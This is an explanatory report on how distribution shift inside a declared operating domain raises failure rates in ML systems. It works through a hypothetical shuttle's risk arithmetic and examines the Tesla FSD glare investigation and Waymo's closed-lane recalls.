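# Distribution shift inside a declared operating domain: how it causes failures and how to monitor for them

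## Declared domains, distribution shift and safety requirements

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases an AI system meets in service and the mix in its training data. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples rather than written rules, so a model that does well on one mix may do worse on another. Engineers usually guard against this by stating in advance the conditions under which the system works, such as motorway driving in daylight or one type of hospital scan, and not using it outside them. But the mix can change even while every case stays within the stated conditions, and the system may then fail more often than its approval allows.

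A hypothetical driverless shuttle runs on city streets and uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. Its makers state that it works on streets with a speed limit of 30 km/h, by day or under street lighting after dark, in dry weather or light rain. In their training recordings, 90% of the pedestrians appear in daylight and 10% after dark.

### The declared domain

A system's declared domain is the set of conditions under which its makers say it will work. Engineers call this the operational design domain (ODD). The car industry takes its definition from J3016, a standard of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2021 edition, which defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These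 include environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

The shuttle's declaration does not specify how often each permitted condition occurs. It permits darkness, so the shuttle complies whether it spends a tenth or nine tenths of its hours in the dark. The same is true of more exact declarations. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It permits distances between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, a sideways angle of up to 4 degrees and a roll of up to 10 degrees either way, and it requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway. It does not specify how many landings come in near the edge of those ranges.

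European aviation guidance comes closer to requiring frequencies. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, distinguishes an "operational domain", which describes the conditions for the whole system, from an ODD, which describes them in finer detail for the part that contains the model, down to the brightness of a camera image or the blur from vibration. EASA adapts SAE's wording but adds that the ODD sets out operating parameters with their "range and distribution", along with any dependence of one parameter's range on another. A developer who follows this wording literally has to say something about how often conditions occur, but how to do so is less clear. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation (2026)* proposes a tabular language for writing such definitions, on the ground that developers have no further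 guidance on them. The wording may also change, since EASA (2026) has circulated a third issue of its concept paper for comment.

No declaration can be complete. A planner of traffic scenarios can describe a junction by its lanes, lights and road users. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a description for a camera would also need illumination, colour and texture, and at the level of pixels the combinations are practically infinite. The declaration therefore stays coarse, and some problems come from conditions it leaves out. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that fall inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside it had it included one more parameter. Low winter sun on a wet street might be such a case for the shuttle, because its ODD permits daylight and light rain but does not specify the height of the sun.

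### What the training data cover and what the model gets right

The training distribution is the mix of cases, with their relative frequencies, from which the developers drew a finite sample as training data. It is distinct from what Dario and colleagues call the model scope, which is the set of inputs on which the model gives the correct output. Tests only sample this set. Dario and colleagues describe it as purely theoretical, because drawing its boundary would require the correct answer and the model's output for every possible input.

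The declared domain, the training data and the inputs handled correctly do not all coincide. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, uses a diagram to show why. Its outermost region, W, holds everything the system could encounter in the world. The declared domain, C, lies inside W, though for a car able to drive anywhere it would fill W. M, the part of the domain that the model has captured from its training data, lies inside C and has holes, labelled B, where the model still makes errors. The review illustrates each gap with a traffic-sign detector, and the shuttle's camera has a counterpart for each.

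| Where the case lies | Traffic-sign detector | Shuttle camera |
|---|---|---|
| In W, outside C | A Chinese sign, for a car built for the European market | A pedestrian in heavy snow |
| In C, outside M | A rare sign that appears in only a few training images | A wheelchair user crossing after dark |
| In a hole B within M | A sign the model never learned, because its developers chose training settings for the best overall score | A walker in a dark coat, common in the recordings and still missed |

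Only the second and third rows matter here, because both cases lie inside the declared domain. An observer on the street would see the same failure in both, a shuttle that doesn't brake for a person, but the causes differ. Hodge and colleagues attribute the part of C outside M to missing or faulty data, and the holes to insufficient or faulty learning. Collecting more recordings is an obvious way to address the first cause, but it is doubtful whether it would address the second.

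The York diagram simplifies by treating whatever lies outside M as poorly covered and therefore suspect. Dario and colleagues separate coverage from correctness. In their version, a model can be right about an input unlike anything in its training data, which is what developers mean by generalisation, and wrong about an input that closely resembles the training data. They draw the training data wholly inside the declared domain, because developers are supposed to collect data to represent it. But in their own runway data set, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64 per cent, lay inside the declared domain, and they had to remove the others before training.

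Diagrams of this sort show which cases fall inside each region but not how often they occur, so describing a change in frequency requires distributions. If the share of the shuttle's pedestrians who appear after dark doubles, no boundary in the York diagram moves, but the model's overall error rate rises because more cases now fall where it is weak.

### Kinds of shift

Write *x* for an input, here a camera image, and *y* for the correct answer, here "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A distribution over cases is then a joint probability p(x, y), which one can factor in two ways:

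p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The term p(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the image, and p(x | y) is the probability of an image given the answer. Hodge and colleagues define each kind of shift by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

In a **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but p(y | x) does not. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The shuttle's declaration permits both day and night operation, so only the proportions change. As winter sets in, the share of pedestrians who appear after dark might rise from 10 to 30 per cent, while the correct label for any given image stays the same.

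In a **label shift**, the frequency of outcomes p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. If a tram stop opens on the route, for example, more images will contain pedestrians, but pedestrians will look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) will usually change too, because a blurred upright shape is more likely to be a person beside a busy stop than on an empty street. A model tuned to the old frequency may then underestimate the probability that the shape is a pedestrian. The York review also counts the arrival of a new class as label shift. Abrecht and colleagues discuss the example of electric scooters, which are absent from many detection data sets, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

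In a **concept shift**, the relation between input and correct answer, p(y | x), changes while the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same. For example, the operator might decide that scooter riders no longer count as pedestrians and need their own category. Some of the correct answers change but the images do not, so a monitor that inspects only the images cannot detect the shift.

Real changes usually combine more than one kind of shift. In another example from the York review, a hospital robot moves from working with staff to working with patients, which changes both its inputs and the relations between inputs and answers. Winter has a similarly mixed effect on the shuttle, since it brings darkness, bulkier clothing and probably fewer people on foot.

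Sampling bias and gradual drift are distinguished by when the difference arises, so each can involve more than one of these kinds of shift. Sampling bias is present from the first day of service because the training data over-represent some cases and under-represent others. Hodge and colleagues list it as a cause of both covariate shift and "semantic" shift, their term for label and concept shift together. They attribute it to data that are too expensive, too dangerous or too infrequent to collect. If the shuttle's makers recorded mostly in summer, their figure of 10 per cent after dark was already wrong for the year as a whole when service began. Gradual drift builds up during service. Abrecht and colleagues name changing seasons, ageing sensors, fashion and new technology among its sources.

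A monitor that compares images from two service periods, such as this month and last spring, may detect drift but will miss sampling bias, because the images can look the same month after month and still differ from the training data.

Not every shift is a defect. Abrecht and colleagues note that developers can deliberately over-sample rare cases with severe consequences. The training data then differ from what the system encounters on the road, but the system may well be safer as a result. A shift is harmful if it causes the system to violate its safety requirement, and benign if it does not.

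### Safety requirement, safety case, monitor and fallback

A safety requirement is a stated limit that the system must keep to, derived from an analysis of how the system could cause harm. Hogde and colleagues describe the usual process, in which engineers start with requirements for the whole system, examine how each component could contribute to a hazard, and then set requirements for each component. For the shuttle, the hazard is a collision with a pedestrian, and the camera contributes to it by failing to detect someone at close range. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the analysis requires the camera to miss no more than 2 in every 100 pedestrians who come within 30 metres.

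A limit of this form is a limit on risk, here meaning the expected rate of a specified error over the cases met in service. Safety engineers often define risk as exposure multiplied by severity, whereas here severity is reflected in the choice of which errors to count. That choice needs care because many wrong outputs do no harm. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a model mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, so the car still stops. Classifying a person as road is far more dangerous than classifying a bus as a truck, but the standard measures used in training weight both mistakes equally.

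The safety case is a structured argument, supported by documented evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. According to Hodge and colleagues, it must be approved before deployment, maintained for as long as the system runs, and show that the system will remain safe as its surroundings change. Much of the evidence consists of test results. But a test result is an average over the test cases, so it supports a claim about performance on the street only if the mix of cases there is similar. EASA includes the same condition in its definitions of generalisation, which is good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, and of a representative data set, which is one whose key characteristics have a distribution similar to that of the actual inputs. A distribution shift can therefore invalidate a premise of the safety case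 even while the shuttle stays within its declared domain.

Detecting when that happens is the job of a monitor, a component or procedure that watches a system in service and raises an alarm. It may be onboard software that checks each image, or a monthly staff review of recorded trips. Different monitors check the declared conditions, how closely inputs resemble the training data, or signs that the model itself has erred. EASA expects applicants to write requirements for monitoring both the ODD and the system's performance, and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

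An alarm is useful only if it triggers a response. The fallback is the safer behaviour the system then switches to. The shuttle might slow to walking pace, pull over, or hand control to a remote operator. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to settle these responses when they specify the system, because the responses shape its architecture. A shuttle that pulls over at every odd shadow is of little use to its passengers, so Dario and colleagues score a monitor on both the dangerous situations it lets through and its "availability cost", the proportion of safe situations it wrongly rejects.

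Anyone who builds or assesses the shuttle's monitor has to answer three questions. Why would the camera miss more than 2 in 100 pedestrians on streets and in weather within the declared domain? When should the alarm sound, given that many shifts are benign and each false alarm stops the shuttle? After a justified alarm, will more recordings of people after dark be enough, or does the fault have a cause that more data cannot fix?

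## How a system can fail without leaving its declared domain

Suppose the shuttle's operator begins with a daytime service. The makers write a narrower declaration that permits only clear days, light rain, and a sun low enough to shine into the camera. The hazard analysis for this service also sets a stricter limit: the camera may miss at most 0.5% of the pedestrians who come within 30 metres. The table shows what the makers measured before release. All the numbers are invented.

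| Condition | Share of pedestrians | Miss rate | Share × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Rain | 15% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| Low sun | 5% | 3% | 0.15% |
| All | 100% | | 0.29% |

The total of 0.29% is well inside the limit. Then winter comes, and the shares become 60, 25 and 15%. The miss rates stay the same, but the total does not:

0.60 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.4% + 0.15 × 3% = 0.61%

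The shuttle now violates its safety requirement, even though every pedestrian appeared in a permitted condition and the camera works as well in each condition as it did at approval.

### Risk as a weighted average

If *w*ₖ is the share of cases that occur under condition *k*, and *e*ₖ is the error rate there, the risk is

R = Σ *w*ₖ · *e*ₖ

The declaration fixes the conditions *k* but not the shares *w*ₖ.

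The sum comes from the study of conventional software, where engineers call the list of shares an operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses it to argue that a failure probability depends on both the program and its user, since one user may meet the inputs that trigger a fault far more often than another user of the same software. Zhao also cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, winter increases how often an existing weakness in the shuttle's camera causes failures.

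Because the risk is an average, it cannot exceed the highest error rate it includes. If the camera missed fewer than 0.5% of pedestrians in all three conditions, no change in their shares could push the risk over the limit. The shuttle is vulnerable because its miss rate in one permitted condition is six times the limit, and its approval depended on that condition staying rare.

Real detectors vary at least as much from one condition to another. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a small test with a vehicle camera in which the average pedestrian detection rate was 100% without rain and 8.3% in rain. Each figure comes from only 100 seconds of recording, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Sample images in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) show a detector that finds cars, buses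 and trucks on a clear day but at night detects one nearby vehicle and misses the pedestrians and buses around it.

A detector that scores well in clear weather can still fall short in other weather. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) compares three detectors over 4,201 simulated weather conditions. The one with the best clear-weather score met the same requirement in 3,007 of them, compared with 2,266 and 489 for the other two. But it was the only one to fall short at one combination of fog and low light, so it could be the worst choice for a route where that combination is common.

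The formula also depends on how engineers group the cases. "Rain" covers both drizzle and steady showers, so its 0.4% is itself an average and will change if showers become more common. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the same sum to language-model agents, recommends groups within which all cases are about equally hard. Finer groups come closer to this, but they soon become too numerous to manage. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) uses 62,500 small cells for a toy problem with two input dimensions, and a camera image has millions of dimensions.

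### Drift without a visible jump

The shuttle can also reach its limit slowly. If one percentage point of pedestrians moves from clear day to low sun each month, starting from the original mix, the risk rises by 0.01 × (3% − 0.1%) = 0.029 percentage points a month.

| Month | Clear day | Rain | Low sun | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.290% |
| 4 | 76% | 15% | 9% | 0.406% |
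| 7 | 73% | 15% | 12% | 0.493% |
| 8 | 72% | 15% | 13% | 0.522% |

The violation comes in the eighth month, which looks no different from the months before it. If the fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a month, the expected number of misses rises from 29 at the start to 52, about three more each month. Chance alone typically moves a count of this size by five to seven in either direction.

An average over the whole fleet can hide the problem. If two depots serve equal numbers of pedestrians, one with the original mix and one with the winter mix, their risks are 0.29% and 0.61%. The fleet average is then 0.45%, which passes, although people near the second depot face a risk above the limit. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case in medicine, where a model predicts unplanned returns to hospital with 85% accuracy at one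 hospital and 83% at another. The difference may not matter clinically, but it can hide a harmful drop in accuracy for one group of patients.

Drift also limits how long a risk estimate stays valid. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) restricts its failure-rate results to the periods between significant changes in the software or its surroundings. This is reasonable when a change happens on a known date, but a drift of one point a month has no obvious place to end one period and begin the next. The method in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) avoids this problem by monitoring the shares in service and recalculating the risk as they change.

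### An estimate that was too low from the start

The risk can also exceed the limit on the first day. Suppose the mix was always 60, 25 and 15% on the streets but 80, 15 and 5% in the makers' test recordings, because the crew preferred to film in good weather. The makers would report a risk of 0.29% when the true risk was 0.61%.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how honest testers can easily arrive at a misleading accuracy figure. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers counted correctly, but their test sets did not match the mix of animals the customer would meet.

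*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) demonstrates sampling bias with a model trained on US census data to predict whether a person has a job. The training data over-represented people aged 25 or under, as a survey near a college campus might. Most of these people are still in education, which makes their employment easy to predict. The model was 69% accurate on the general population. A new model trained on the same data, reweighted to match that population, reached 80%, so the skewed proportions accounted for much of the lost accuracy.

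Testing often fails to expose such a bias because the test data come from the same source as the training data. Abrecht and colleagues warn that the resulting error in the estimate stays hidden unless someone checks the model's behaviour on the population it will serve. They describe another fault with the same effect, in which almost identical frames from one video end up in both the training and the test set. The test then partly measures memorisation, so the estimate is too favourable even if the mix of conditions is right.

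### Conditions that the declaration does not name

Now suppose the shares stay at 80, 15 and 5%, but the supplier changes the coating on the camera lens. The new coating scatters more light, which raises the miss rate in low sun from 3 to 9% but does not change it in other conditions. The risk is 0.44% when half the shuttles have the new lens and 0.59% when all of them do.

The declaration does not include lens coatings, so a declared-domain monitor has nothing to check. An engineer who tracks only the three named conditions will see the camera perform worse in low sun for no apparent reason. The old 3% held only for the old lens, just as the 0.4% for rain held only for a certain mix of drizzle and showers. Hodge and colleagues list other causes that a description of streets and weather would not include, such as a camera mounting that wears out and vibrates, or a software module that assumes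 Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

A hidden condition does more damage when the mix changes too:

| | Old lens | New lens |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix (80, 15, 5%) | 0.29% | 0.59% |
| Winter mix (60, 25, 15%) | 0.61% | 1.51% |

The winter mix alone adds 0.32 percentage points and the new lens alone adds 0.30, but together they add 1.22 because winter triples the number of pedestrians exposed to the worse miss rate. An assessor who tests each change separately and adds up the results would expect a total of 0.91%.

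Singh and colleagues split such a change into two steps. They first change the input distribution while keeping the old error rates, then apply the new error rates to the new distribution. For the shuttle, this gives 0.32 points for the mix and 0.90 for the lens. The order matters because an engineer who introduced the lens first would attribute only 0.30 points to it.

### Features that predicted the answer only in the training data

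A model may learn to rely on a feature that accompanied the answer in its training data but isn't reliably connected to it. Suppose the shuttle's makers filmed low sun only from a vehicle waiting at zebra crossings, so nearly every pedestrian in those recordings stands on white stripes. Glare blurs a person's outline but leaves the stripes visible, so the network reduces its training error by responding to the stripes. It does well in tests on similar recordings because they also contain the stripes, but it misses many people who cross between parked cars in low sun.

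Researchers call this a spurious correlation. In the formula, low sun covers two groups of cases, people on crossings and people elsewhere. The 3% miss rate is an average over both groups, and the data contain very few cases from the second.

In 2021, researchers at DeepMind ran a large set of controlled experiments on this and two other kinds of shift. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, took six image collections and chose two attributes in each, one as the correct answer and one as a distraction. In the simplest collection the answer was a shape (heart, ellipse or square) and the distraction was its colour. They assumed that only the frequencies of the attributes differ between training and testing, while a blue heart looks like a blue heart in both. In every test set, all combinations were equally common. They altered the training sets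 as follows:

- **Spurious correlation.** Each colour went with one shape, apart from a small number of counterexamples. In a collection of tissue images, all the images from a given hospital showed tumours or none did.
- **Low-data drift.** Some attribute values were very rare. The model might see only a few blue shapes, for example.
- **Unseen data shift.** Those values were missing from training altogether.

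The study covered 19 training methods and more than 85,000 trained models. Many methods improved on standard training, but none was best throughout. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent gains came from using a second network to generate extra images with the distracting attribute changed. Pretraining on a large general image collection worked best for low-data drift, but it did not always help on the two most realistic collections, the tissue images and the wildlife-camera photographs.

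The results also depended on which attribute the models had to name. Every method was almost perfect at naming the colour of a shape the models had never seen, but the models did worse at naming the shape when the colour was new. An engineer therefore cannot predict how much the shuttle's error rate will rise just from knowing that a condition is unseen.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, extended the work to shifts that occur together. They evaluated 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets from eight collections, using more than 100,000 models. Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift. It was harder than the other two combined, and adding either of them to it made almost no difference. Unlike the DeepMind team, they found that a method that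 helped against one kind of shift tended to help against the others.

They also tested general vision-language models from before 2025, such as GPT-4o, without training them on the task. The models averaged 82% on the constructed shifts but 32% on three real-world collections of wildlife, satellite and tissue images. These models are now old, and some results changed greatly with the wording of the question, so the figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The gap does suggest that success on an artificial shift is weak evidence of success on a natural one.

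A safety engineer could not directly use an error rate from either set of experiments, because the constructed tests make every combination equally common, and on a real street some are more common than others. The experiments show that these shifts can cause failures and that remedies vary in their effect, but the size of the harm depends on how often each combination occurs in the actual service and the system's error rate on it.

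### When the answers or the surroundings change

A system can also fail through concept shift, in which the relation between input and correct answer changes. This is rarely a problem for a pedestrian detector, because the correct label for an image of a person stays the same. But suppose the shuttle also predicts whether someone at the kerb is about to step into the road. If the city removes a pedestrian light, people who used to wait may now cross, making those predictions wrong more often.

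Sometimes the relation only appears to change because the model lacks a variable, such as the lens coating in the shuttle example. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on data from West Virginia and left out education. The model was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. People with the same recorded details could therefore have different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

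Using a system can itself cause a shift. If the shuttle proves popular, the operator may add trips in the early morning and late afternoon, when the sun is low. That alone could produce the drift of one point a month. Once pedestrians learn that the shuttle always brakes for them, more of them may step out close in front of it, which leaves the camera less time to detect them. If the makers retrain the network on recordings that the shuttle saved only when it detected someone, the training data will not include the people it missed.

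These feedback effects are plausible, but there is less evidence for them than for the other routes. Cai and colleagues list changes in user behaviour as one cause of a changed relation, but their experiments examine other causes. Abrecht and colleagues analyse only perception tasks without feedback loops.

### Errors that need no shift

Some of the camera's failures are not caused by a shift. With the original mix of conditions, a fleet that meets 10,000 pedestrians a month will miss about eight of them on clear days, the most common condition. These are errors on familiar inputs, which the York diagram shows as holes. If the safety limit had been 0.2%, the shuttle would have exceeded it even with the mix on which its makers tested it.

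Neural networks can fail on inputs very close to ones they handle well. Abrecht and colleagues describe a detector that recognized a monkey in a picture but identified it as a person after researchers pasted a guitar over it. In a video, a detector may find an object in one frame and lose it in the next, nearly identical frame, even if the weather and traffic have not changed.

To separate the causes, an engineer can recalculate the risk with the current miss rates and the original shares. After the change of season, this gives 0.29%, so the change in mix caused the violation. With the new lens, it gives 0.59%, so the miss rates must have changed. If the result is above the limit and the miss rates match those from before release, the system was never good enough for its requirement.

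### When a shift is harmless

Many shifts don't violate the requirement. Each percentage point of pedestrians that shifts from clear day to rain raises the risk by only 0.003 percentage points. Starting from the original mix, 70 points could shift before the risk reached the 0.5% limit, and 85% of pedestrians would then be in rain. A shift to low sun reaches the same limit at just over 7 points. A large, obvious change in the weather can therefore be harmless while a different change a tenth of its size is harmful. A shift away from low sun makes the shuttle safer, even though it departs from the training distribution just as much.

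The same disturbance can also matter in one situation but not another. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines driving models under sensor noise and finds that a single noise limit for all traffic is stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios.

Making the inputs look alike does not guarantee safety either. Cai and colleagues studied a method that trains a network to represent old and new satellite images so similarly that a second network cannot tell them apart. The method reduced the loss from differences in the inputs, but the relation between the network's internal features and the correct answer became less stable. Overall, the method did no better on the new images than ordinary training.

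Finally, a shift may be harmful by one measure and benign by another. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested five models that predict where road users will go next, using about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes. They counted a miss when none of a model's predicted paths came close enough to the true one, and a collision when a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path. One test held out the scenes with the most background road users (those irrelevant to the car's own behaviour) and masked these road users. Another held out the scenes that required the most anticipation to avoid an accident. The table shows the average change in each error, compared with scenes like those in training.

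| Test scenes | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| Many background road users, masked | +26.3% | −21.9% |
| High safety relevance | +2.0% | +25.6% |

An engineer who watched only the miss rate would worry about the second row and overlook the third. If the safety requirement limits collisions, the engineer should worry about the third row instead.

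## Failures in service: cars, hospitals and chatbots

The shuttle's risk is easy to calculate because its numbers are invented. With real systems, investigators usually know how many failures people reported, but not how often the system met the conditions in which they happened. This makes it hard to tell whether the failures came from a change in the mix of cases or from a weakness that was there from the start.

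### Tesla: glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. It relies only on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added monitoring software called a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see properly and alert the driver, who is the fallback.

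The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened investigation EA26002 into this monitor on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes. One crash killed a person and another injured someone. In the crashes the agency has reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

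Tesla started work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improved monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the loss of vision from glare. Even if it does, it may not help with fog or dust, which hide objects instead of flooding the sensor with light. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its inquiry in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the improved monitor or which cars had it.

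Tesla's statements leave it unclear whether these conditions lay inside FSD's declared domain. SAE's definition covers driver assistance as well as driverless cars, so Tesla could have declared a domain that excludes low sun or thick fog, but its public statements suggest no such limits. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, quotes Elon Musk's reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight: "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". But Tesla warns in its owner's manuals that poor visibility and bright light can impair the system, and leaves the driver to judge when this happens. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether its public statements match the capabilities it designed, and in which kinds of poor visibility it expects FSD to keep working, hand over to the driver or fail to recognise the problem.

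On any practical reading, FSD's operating domain included ordinary glare. NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common in driving, and it counts only crashes in which FSD was engaged at some point in the 15 seconds before the crash. Whether the domain included dense fog is less clear. A company can leave the boundary of a driver-assistance system vague because the driver is supposed to handle whatever the system cannot. But a driver who can see the road well enough through the windscreen may not realize that the cameras cannot.

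The letter, dated 2 July 2026, shows how much the agency still had to find out. It asks for:

- the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data Tesla used to train and test two versions of the monitor, with their counts of correct, false and missed alarms;
- the time between a condition coming into view, the monitor recognising it and the driver receiving an alert;
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime;
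- any changes that Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and what they cost in missed detections.

NHTSA sent the letter while its investigation was still open, and called the defect "alleged" throughout. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. An engineering analysis can lead the agency to seek a recall, Transport Topics reported in March. Tesla did not immediately comment for that report.

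The regulator's documents are fairly strong evidence that alarms came late or not at all, but they do not establish distribution shift as the cause. Foggy and dusty scenes may have been too rare in the training data, which is presumably why NHTSA wants the counts. But a camera facing the sun may not capture the vehicle ahead at all, and no amount of training would let a model detect a vehicle that is missing from the image. Dropping radar changed the system itself. In the terms of the shuttle example, that could have raised the miss rate in glare while the share of glare stayed the same.

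NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for mileage in fog or glare, so even a full answer would not give a crash rate for each condition. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying these crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

### Waymo: closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, so the company has to agree a declared domain with its regulators. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expanded domain on 21 November 2025, which added more of Northern and Southern California. By spring 2026 the cars were also driving on freeways. Roadworks are common on freeways, so a car will meet them without leaving a domain that includes freeways, and it must recognise the closure and keep out.

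Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, describes 13 occasions on which the company's cars entered closed lanes. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more such entries in the autumn, citing the documents for the November recall.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | What happened | Waymo's response |
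|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | In Phoenix, cars passed ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | In the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Included these entries in the November recall |
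| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Stopped freeway trips nationwide after California's ban |

Twelve of the 13 spring entries fell on two days. If one car mishandles a closure, any other car with the same software that passes it can do the same, so failures of this kind are likely to occur in groups. An operator who treats the entries as independent would underestimate how many can happen in an evening.

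The June report gives two explanations, which may both apply. The cars may not have recognised the construction zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Only the first is clearly a failure of recognition that unrepresentative training data could explain. In the second, a car could identify the cones correctly and still steer between them because its planning software ranked the dangers wrongly. Waymo left blank the report's fields for the cause and for any warning that might precede the failure.

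The monitor the report describes is a group of people, Waymo's Field Safety Committee. The committee began to review the April events on 20 April, nine days after the first. In May it met the day after the cars drove through the cones and restricted freeway driving until the company could find and address the causes. Waymo described the problem to Quartz (2026) as "an area of improvement" and stressed that its restrictions were voluntary.

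Waymo amended its report on 2 July to describe the fix. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might already be inside one. That last function is an onboard monitor with a fallback. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the software.

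The second round shows that this fix was not sufficient, though it may have had some effect. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet grew in between, and the published counts do not include freeway miles or the number of closures the cars met, so the rate per closure may have fallen a good deal or hardly at all. The November recall also covers a wider group of 4,488 vehicles, including a newer generation of the driving system, and refers to closed lanes in general, so some of the autumn cases may have had causes that the June software did not address.

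California's regulator was more concerned that the incidents kept happening. Its spokesman, whom Rivers quotes, called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. A day after three of the cars drove into one such zone, another tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway trips across the country. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* describes that suspension as voluntary.

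Waymo attributes the entries to unusual circumstances and says none caused a collision or injury. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the company was still working on a remedy. Waymo says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That may well be true, but an average over all driving could hide a weakness at closed lanes.

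The other November recall concerns junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Waymo, a car followed an officer's directions but did not stay stopped when something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. The failure looks more like a fault in how the system retains an instruction than a result of a changed mix of cases, because the car had evidently recognised the signal and went wrong once it could no longer detect the officer. Such junctions are rare, though, and the training data may have contained few of them.

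NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier Waymo fix worked. The company updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations under review happened after that update.

### Hospitals: accuracy lost and accuracy kept

Hospital models leave better evidence, because doctors eventually record what was wrong with the patient and researchers can compare the predictions with the diagnoses.

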